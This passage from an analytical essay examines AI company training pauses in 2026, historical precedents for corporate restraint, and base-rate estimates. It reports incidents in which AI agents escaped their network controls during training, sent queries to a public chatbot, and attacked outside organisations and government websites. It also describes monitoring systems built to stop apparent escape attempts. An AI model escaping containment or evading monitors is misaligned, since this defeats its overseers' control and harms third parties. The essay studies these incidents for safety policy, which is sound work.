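Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development for safety. The halt was limited, and OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, its researchers were each running more experiments on average than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Many of those experiments may have been small, so OpenAI was not necessarily making progress at its usual speed, but its research had not stopped.

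OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring may end up costing more, since the expense continues for as long as the monitoring does, while the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, and has said it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

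### The second pause, in September

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its network controls during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes searching or executing code.

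This is the September delay mentioned in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), and it was separate from the summer pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was slightly shorter if OpenAI took some time to extend it from the affected run to everything else. OpenAI explained its new offline training environments on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

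It is less clear when OpenAI's largest planned run went ahead. It was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI might have started it in early September, before the second escape. If not, the second pause would have delayed it until at least 1 October, more than six weeks after the August announcement. The October date applies to the most capable models in general, so it does not show when this run began.

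The September pause was the broadest of the four because it covered all training of OpenAI's most capable models. It also had a better rule for ending. OpenAI had to close a specific gap and test the repair before resuming, whereas it had described the earlier pause mainly by its length. But the second escape is evidence that OpenAI had resumed too soon in August. Kahn similarly says the escape suggests that the security measures OpenAI had adopted in between were insufficient.

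### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Either the pause began after the August statement, or Anthropic did not consider it a slowdown.

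*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, so the pause looks like part of a longer effort. Anthropic revealed less than OpenAI did about which training it had stopped.

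Employees may have influenced both companies. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted both the letter and OpenAI's first pause, so the order of events does not show that the letter caused the pauses, though some people in the industry saw them as its direct result.

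Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies still did not seem to be using the extra time for serious preventative controls.

### The statements of 12 September

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Washington time, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind,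 said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work.

None of the four announced a halt that day. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Anthropic committed to one immediate step, giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman likewise said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

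The companies kept releasing models. OpenAI had released Astra by October, less than three months after announcing that it would slow the model down, and released an updated version in November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. These releases did not break any promise made on 12 September, since nobody had promised to stop releasing models, but they are a reason not to count that day's statements as halts.

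David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected the leaders wanted rules that would protect their companies from competition. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI paused eight days later, but only because another agent had escaped. Anthropic's delay in November was a better answer to Sacks, because no incident had forced it.

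### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

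Some reports misdescribed the delay. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but Anthropic had postponed a training run. Existing Claude models stayed on sale. The company's other research and development also continued (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and did not match Anthropic's delay.

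### What does six weeks achieve?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September he argued that democracies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead over China. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

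Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have instead tried to measure the effect on AI capabilities. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

These figures are compatible because Amodei is describing when one training run starts, while the forecasters estimate when AI becomes dangerous. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November and can make up much of the lost time. Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, which implies that Anthropic would make up nearly all of it. Nobody can check the forecasters'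 model against past experience, so the exact figure deserves little confidence, but the reasoning is sound.

For the same reason, Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period, which would slow the use of AI to improve AI. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of fastest progress, the model's median estimate is that AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This comparison somewhat favours the waiting period, because it assumes that Anthropic applies the rule repeatedly, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Anthropic has so far adopted the rule only as an experiment.

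How much the delay hurts Anthropic also depends on its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, said that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic may simply have lost a lead that it gained while OpenAI was dealing with its escaped agents. The delay would then hurt Anthropic less, though it would still slow the frontier as a whole.

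Another reader asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend its computing power on the later stages of training. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because they do not know Anthropic's schedule. But hundreds of employees probably do, and a false claim by the chief executive of a newly public company would expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment. The transfer of more than 100 people is further evidence that Anthropic changed its plans.

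Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan. By contrast, Merck's fell 27 percent when it withdrew Vioxx. Apparently, investors either did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much or thought a more cautious company would be worth more in the long run. The share price is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up, because Amodei's essay contained other news and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that the delay was very costly to Anthropic's owners.

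Amodei (2026) claims more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice because of circumstances. Anthropic's decisions to delay Claude in 2022 and restrict the release of Mythos support Amodei's claim, but it also weakened its scaling policy, which supports Mowshowitz's more qualified view.

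Lifland and Amodei disagree about more than the six weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one, and he sees the November delay as a small step towards a much larger slowdown. Amodei rejects such a pause because he believes that companies can make AI safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first, but he considers the delay a useful example for other companies.

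### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and China

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies with training pauses in this record. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause at the start of September, Nolan called it the second of the leading AI laboratories to reveal one, which implies that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had not disclosed one. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing ten days later, but that is not evidence that either man's company stopped anything. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

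The difference may partly reflect what each company chose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to publicise their pauses because they had recent public incidents to explain.

Chinese developers have made even fewer public gestures of this kind. Berkowitz wrote in September that "no one in China" was having a similar moment. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to continue, because a pause by the leading American companies would give them a chance to catch up.

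### Coding the halts

OpenAI's two pauses are best coded as "threatened". Its agents had attacked other organisations and affected government websites in the United States and Australia, so the company was likely to face lawsuits and new rules if it carried on unchanged. Anthropic's summer pause belongs in the same group, but the case is weaker because its incidents caused less public alarm.

The November delay is closer to "unforced". No authority had asked for it, and Amodei used the same essay to call for laws that would let the government block training. Someone classifying cases more strictly would point out that Congress was already considering restrictions and that a company can improve its position by moving first. But delaying one training run by six weeks was unlikely to prevent legislation.

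| Decision | Kind | How free? | What did it cost? | Extent | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Withheld release | Unforced | Little, as it had no product to sell | Partial, in stages | Almost nine months |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022 | Withheld release | Unforced | Possibly the first popular chatbot | Full for the release | About six months |
| AI laboratories, six-month pause, 2023 | Refusal | None halted | Nothing | None | None |
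| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, 2025 | Withdrawn release | Unforced | Little, as an older version was ready | Partial | Permanent for that update |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | Withheld release | Unforced | About two months of public sales | Partial, as selected organisations had access | About two months |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, July–August 2026 | Pause in training | Threatened | Delays, and millions of dollars to investigate | Partial | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
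| Anthropic, unreleased models, summer 2026 | Pause in training | Threatened | Unknown | Partial | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September 2026 | Pause in training | Threatened | Unknown | Partial, but all training of those models | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | Pause in training | Unforced | Six weeks of a lead of perhaps a few months | Partial, pretraining only | At least six weeks planned |

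## Which past cases resemble a frontier AI pause?

No past case closely resembles a long pause by a leading AI company. Biologists in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012 stopped because of harm they predicted but had not seen, as an AI developer would, though they had no product to sell. Drug makers have given up valuable products, but usually after patients had died. Companies that depended on a single product, as AI developers do, mostly refused to stop.

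### What would a costly pause involve?

Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI stopped training new frontier models for at least six months but kept selling its existing ones. Five features would make this a harder decision than any of the 2026 pauses.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI models. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and Anthropic more than $11.5 billion, according to Liu's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Sales would continue during the pause, but customers would start to leave once rivals released better models. Losses would therefore grow as the pause went on, whereas a recall costs most at the start.

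The leading AI developer's rivals are only months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts while another, six months behind, carries on. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that the follower would need twelve months to catch up. It needs more than six because much of its progress (81 percent at first, in the model) comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative and concern countries, but the leading American companies are closer to equal in computing power. Their leads are also usually shorter than six months, so a company that paused for that long would probably lose its lead.

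AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026, but the main reason for a long pause would be fear of much worse harm in the future.

There is also no agreed test for resuming. Liu reports that when OpenAI announced its first pause, internet users asked how outsiders could check that the company had met its own conditions. Some suspected that AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

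Finally, staff, investors and governments would put conflicting pressures on AI companies. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2026 employees' letter on pacing, according to Nolan. But the week OpenAI disclosed its pause, some of its shareholders were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. In Washington, calls for restrictions compete with the wish to stay ahead of China.

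### Scoring the earlier cases

The table lists nine halts and eight refusals. Each case gets one point for every feature it shares with a costly AI pause, and half a point for "partly". The selection favours well-documented cases with something at stake, and leaves out ordered halts and AI cases. The share of halts in the table therefore doesn't show how often halts happen, and only comparisons between rows are useful.

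A product is central if it supplied a large part of revenue, and partly central if roughly a tenth of sales or profits depended on it. Rivals are close if they could have taken the lead or the sales within about a year. They are partly close if the main ones also stopped, faced the same limits or offered only imperfect alternatives. A permanent exit, or a halt that only awaits a specific repair or study, scores "no" on the missing-test criterion. For scientists, pressure from colleagues counts as staff pressure. Pressure scores "partly" if it came only from advisers or local authorities.

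| Decision | Outcome | Central to revenue? | Close rivals? | Harm mostly predicted? | No agreed test for resuming? | Pressure to stop? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A six-month AI pause* | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Joliot, fission results, 1939 | Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Halt | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | Halt | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
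| Ethyl, leaded petrol, 1925 | Halt | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 3 |
| Ethyl, leaded petrol, 1970s | Refusal | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 3 |
| DuPont, CFCs, 1980 | Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | Halt | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 2.5 |
| Tobacco companies, 1954 | Refusal | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2.5 |
| Johnson & Johnson, Tylenol, 1982 | Halt | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | 2 |
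| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | Halt | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 2 |
| Merck, Vioxx, 2004 | Halt | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | 2 |
| Merck, Vioxx, 2000 | Refusal | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 |
| Johns-Manville, asbestos, 1949 | Refusal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Boeing, 737 MAX, 2018 | Refusal | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Pfizer, torcetrapib, 2006 | Halt | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | 1.5 |
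| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | Halt | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | 1.5 |
| General Motors, ignition switch, 2005 | Refusal | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |

Several scores are debatable. Ethyl depended on leaded petrol in 1925, but its owners, Standard Oil and General Motors, did not, so scoring the owners instead would change the first "yes" to "no". The 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, but Boeing also sold other airliners and military equipment. The heart attacks among Vioxx patients in 2000 were real, and they score "partly" only because Merck still had another explanation for them. The tests column is least reliable for refusals, because there it describes a halt that never happened.

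The AI row is also debatable, because it describes a pause long enough to lose customers. Anthropic's six-week delay in November put little revenue at risk, so it would score lower.

### What separates the halts from the refusals?

The halts and the refusals resemble an AI pause about equally, averaging 2.4 and 2.5 points. Ethyl's two decisions have the same score, although one was a halt and the other a refusal. Individual features distinguish halts from refusals better than the overall score does.

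Only one of the five decisions about a central product was a halt (Ethyl's in 1925), compared with eight of the other twelve. This fits the idea that companies protect the products they depend on, but chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in nine. That would rise to about one in four if a coder changed Boeing's product to "partly" central.

Pressure looks like a better predictor. Every halt followed at least some pressure to stop, while five of the eight refusals came without any. Chance would produce a pattern at least this strong less than one time in a hundred. However, four of the nine halts score only "partly" on pressure. If those count as "no", the figure rises to about two times in five. Hindsight weakens the evidence further, because historians look for the causes of a halt and usually find someone who had called for one. The calculations also treat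 all seventeen decisions as independent, although three companies appear twice.

Comparing each of those three companies with itself may be more informative than the totals, because it removes many other differences. DuPont fought limits on CFCs in 1980 but agreed to give them up in 1988, after governments had signed a treaty that would limit its rivals too. Merck kept selling Vioxx in 2000 but withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial had ruled out its preferred explanation. Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while an outside committee studied the danger for a few months, but it went to court in the 1970s when the government wanted a lasting reduction. An AI company might likewise be more willing to stop if its rivals had to stop too, if the evidence left it no good reason to continue, or if an outside body would decide within months whether it could resume. Three pairs of decisions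 cannot establish any of this, but each condition would also reduce what the company lost by stopping or make continuing harder to defend.

### What other researchers have learned from restraint

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at AI Impacts. Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Since the project collects only cases of restraint, it can explain restraint but cannot measure how common it is. AI Impacts estimates the value that each case of restraint gave up:

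| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

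These sums are comparable to the stakes in AI, but whoever held back would not have received most of the money. The geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost of geoengineering at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and compares who would gain. A large country might come out about $10 billion a year ahead. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and might lose customers. An earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more.

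AI Impacts does not know whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues support that expectation and make all three cases weaker guides to how a company would behave.

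In a nuclear study published on the same day under the same main title, AI Impacts calculates what the United States lost by making new reactors too expensive. Under different rules, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Moving a fifth of American generation, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, mainly because safety rules became stricter and changed often. Italy closed all its nuclear plants by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum, and Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. In each country governments, regulators or voters made the choice, so this is evidence about what an alarmed public can impose on an industry. Such restraint can also weaken. Guerra and Khlaaf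 (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the AI industry's demands are now undermining nuclear regulation.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can restrain even a very valuable technology, particularly when regulators enforce them. It also concludes that limiting the use of a technology slows its development, because engineers learn less about making it cheap and safe. Finally, it argues that scientists have the most influence early on. Before 2006, an informal taboo kept papers on geoengineering to one or two a year. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo, the number passed 50 by 2009. AI is past that early stage, since AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users and large research staffs.

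The most useful lesson for an AI pause probably comes from the challenge trials. Ethics boards are blamed if they approve a trial that goes badly and get little credit if it goes well, which makes them cautious. AI Impacts suggests considering similar boards for AI. In an AI company, by contrast, the executives who decide whether to pause are also responsible for growth.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, points out that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the United States abandoned a radio communications project that relied on half a billion copper needles in orbit. Maas has also compiled a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

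Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces, and because historians later assume it would never have worked. This seems right for weapons and large state projects. For companies, refusals to stop also go unrecorded, which biases estimates of restraint upward. Many of Maas's examples had little to do with safety. Elite rivalries ended the French hovertrain, and Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to petrol cars' masculine image, though the limits of early batteries are a more obvious explanation.

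Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Actors who held back alone often expected development to be long and uncertain, with nothing to sell in the meantime. Often a single institution controlled the project, or the public disliked it. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The essay was written before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product.

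### Is the race as unavoidable as it looks?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people commonly slow valuable technologies out of caution. Grace's examples include genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning and much medical research. The United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most of the examples involve regulation or stigma, so they are better evidence that societies can slow a technology than that companies will do so voluntarily.

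Grace also questions whether AI developers are really in an arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. In one of Grace's simple games, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and all goes well, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs both players 10. The average result for a player is:

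| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

A player should therefore copy the rival, and if each trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build. With these payoffs, though, a player should always build if the probability of catastrophe is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a probability of about 8 percent.

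The game gives less support to a pause by one company. If the rival is certain to build, the player should build too unless catastrophe is more than 90 percent likely, however bad the catastrophe would be. This result depends on the assumption that a second developer adds no danger. In reality, a second developer might add considerable danger by causing its own accidents or making the first one hurry. The disagreement over pausing alone is largely about how much risk a company removes by stopping when its competitors continue.

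### The 150-year claim

A blunter argument against any pause is that nobody in the past 150 years has effectively banned a technology that was very powerful and also profitable or militarily useful. The usual counterexample is CFCs, which governments phased out even though they were profitable and industries worldwide relied on them. Another is human cloning, which governments condemned in a United Nations declaration despite its possible medical uses.

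Defenders of the claim can reply that CFCs had substitutes, which kept refrigerators working and which DuPont expected to make money from. Leaded petrol, which every country has now stopped selling for cars, also had a substitute, and Italy could generate electricity without nuclear power. Human cloning had no substitute, but nobody had built a business on it.

The CFC example refutes the claim as usually worded, unless "powerful" is defined to exclude every technology people have given up. It is harder to refute the narrower claim that nobody has stopped a technology that was already very profitable and had no good substitute. But that claim has rarely been tested, because most products have some alternative. It is also about permanent bans, which are much more demanding than a pause. During a pause, a company can use its existing model as a substitute for its next one. The existing model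 is a good substitute at first but becomes a worse one as competitors improve theirs, which is one more reason to expect short pauses rather than long ones.

People also use precedents for purposes other than prediction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that an analogy can still supply concepts, warn of policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, some of the works cite the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy as proof that governments once took such ideas seriously. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it does not extend to base rates, because a frequency taken from dissimilar cases is a poor estimate.

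### For and against the Asilomar comparison

Supporters of an AI pause often cite the recombinant DNA moratorium. Thorsteinson doubts that a voluntary AI moratorium would work and lists several differences between the two cases. Molecular biology was a small field based mostly in the United States, while AI research is huge and global. The rewards for building transformative AI are far greater. The biologists expected to resume within months, but an effective AI pause would ideally last much longer, probably with no set end. Thorsteinson adds that the Soviet weapons programme carried on and that AI companies ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

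The size of the field is the weakest of these objections. Many thousands of people work on AI, but only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. The biologists of 1974 needed every laboratory that could obtain the right enzymes to cooperate. An AI pause would need fewer organizations to agree, though they would have to include some Chinese companies.

Who is asking for restraint has also changed since 2023. The 1974 letter was influential partly because Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from the technique, signed it. Most signatories of the 2023 letter did not run AI companies. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories in 2026 included the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers. However,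 the AI employees did not have to give up anything immediately, because they asked the government to help build a way of slowing down later, whereas the biologists gave up particular experiments at once and asked colleagues to join them.

The strongest objection to comparing Asilomar with an AI pause is that the incentives differ. Most biologists in 1974 depended on the National Institutes of Health, which gained nothing if they hurried. AI companies depend on investors who want growth, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, and recommends a joint pause with verification. Asilomar is therefore a reasonable model of how respected insiders might start a short halt,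 but a poor guide to whether companies would keep to a long one.

### Drug trials as a model for triggers

Drug trials with stopping rules may be a better comparison than Asilomar for a developer that has promised to halt under stated conditions. Pfizer agreed in advance to a limit on deaths in its torcetrapib trial, and gave up the expensive project on the day an outside board reported that the trial had crossed it. The Asilomar biologists and the influenza researchers faced no such commercial loss, and they decided when to stop without a rule set in advance.

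Drug trials and AI triggers also both come during development, before the new product has customers. A company can more easily keep an early promise to stop if someone else decides when it applies, because executives then can't reinterpret the evidence once they know how much stopping will cost.

The first problem with comparing an AI pause to the torcetrapib trial is measuring the danger. The trial's board could count deaths in two similar groups of patients. There is no comparison group for an AI catastrophe, so developers test what a model can do, and people can disagree about how much danger a given ability creates. A trial's stopping rule also allows some harm before the trial ends. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the number of units built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a pause triggered by casualties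 would come too late.

Drug companies also have less freedom to ignore the rule, because a regulator can stop the trial and decides whether to approve the drug. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, and when competition increased, Anthropic removed its original pledge to stop. Even in medicine, an independent board may not stop a trial when it should. The Vioxx board, for example, let the trial comparing the drug with naproxen continue.

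Pfizer's halt was also permanent. It abandoned torcetrapib and went on selling other medicines, so it never needed criteria for deciding when to resume. An AI developer would need them, because it would want to resume work on its next model, which would replace nearly everything it sells.

Some of these gaps could narrow. ABC News reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". Outsiders could then judge whether a developer had reached its trigger, much as a monitoring board does. OpenAI already has one automatic trigger. According to Nolan, its monitoring system is designed to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Stopping is therefore the default, as it is under a good trial rule. But the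 trigger applies to individual tasks and training runs, which are far easier to interrupt than a company's whole frontier programme.

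## What base rate do the cases suggest?

The cases suggest that a leading AI company has perhaps a 20 to 60 percent chance of pausing some of its training for safety in a given year. The chance that it stops all frontier training for six months while its rivals continue is probably below 4 percent. Both estimates rest on a handful of cases, and changing one assumption can halve or double them.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

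Dividing halts by opportunities works badly when there are few cases. If companies had three chances to halt and took none, the division gives 0 percent, but nobody should be certain that they never will. Two standard formulas avoid this problem. For k halts in n opportunities, they are:

- Laplace's rule: (k + 1) / (n + 2)
- The Jeffreys estimate: (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Laplace's rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the cases and takes the average. This is the same as adding one imaginary halt and one imaginary refusal to the count. The Jeffreys estimate starts with more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent, which amounts to adding half a halt and half a refusal. For no halts in three opportunities, Laplace's rule gives 20 percent and the Jeffreys estimate gives 13 percent. With hundreds of cases, both are close to the number of halts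 divided by the number of opportunities.

The same method gives a 95 percent interval, which covers the middle 95 percent of the updated probability distribution. Under Laplace's assumption, this is a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown rate, with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For no halts in three cases, the parameters are 1 and 4, and the interval runs from 1 to 60 percent. For two halts in twelve, they are 3 and 11, and the interval runs from 5 to 45 percent. These intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample. Miscoded and missing cases can add much larger errors.

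### A rate for each class

The table applies both formulas to the counts from the earlier cases.

| Class | Halts and opportunities | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% interval (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls of household goods that the American regulator sought, 2025 | 422 of 541 | 78% | 78% | 74–81% |
| American car safety investigations closed 2009–21 | 309 of 577 | 54% | 54% | 49–58% |
| Calls for scientists to stop | 6 of 13 | 47% | 46% | 23–71% |
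| Decisions by Pfizer, Merck, GM and Boeing about dangerous products | 3 of 8 | 40% | 39% | 14–70% |
| New drugs that later left the American market or received the most serious warning | 16 of 56 | 29% | 29% | 18–42% |
| Decisions about a company's central product | 1 of 5 | 29% | 25% | 4–64% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked in 2023 to pause for six months | 0 of 3 | 20% | 13% | 1–60% |

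The first five rows together give 756 halts in 1,195 opportunities, or 63 percent. The sample is large, but 94 percent of the opportunities concern American recalls of cars and household goods, where companies face legal pressure to act and can usually keep selling other products. The thirteen calls to scientists barely affect the total. Using 63 percent to forecast an AI pause would therefore assume that stopping a frontier training programme is similar to recalling a consumer product.

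The narrow intervals in the top rows are misleading for the same reason. They show only that the recall rate is known precisely, not that it is relevant to a frontier AI pause.

Coding decisions can matter more than sample size. For the calls to scientists, a strict coder found one success in eleven and a generous coder nine in thirteen. Laplace's rule gives an interval of 2 to 38 percent for the strict count and 42 to 87 percent for the generous one, so the two do not overlap.

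The bottom two rows are the closest to a long AI pause, but they contain the least evidence. The five decisions about central products are hand-picked famous cases. The three AI companies were all answering the same letter, so they could reasonably count as one refusal. Laplace's rule would then give 33 percent instead of 20, because with so few cases the estimate depends heavily on the formula.

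### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Estimating a yearly rate requires counting company-years. Three companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) over the three years from 2023 to 2025 make nine company-years, and none of them announced a training pause in that time. Laplace's rule puts each company's chance of announcing one in a given year at (0 + 1) / (9 + 2), or about 9 percent. The Jeffreys estimate is (0 + 0.5) / (9 + 1), or 5 percent.

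In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. If we count 2026 as a complete year, two out of twelve company-years included a pause.

| What counts | Company-years with a pause | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% interval (Laplace) |
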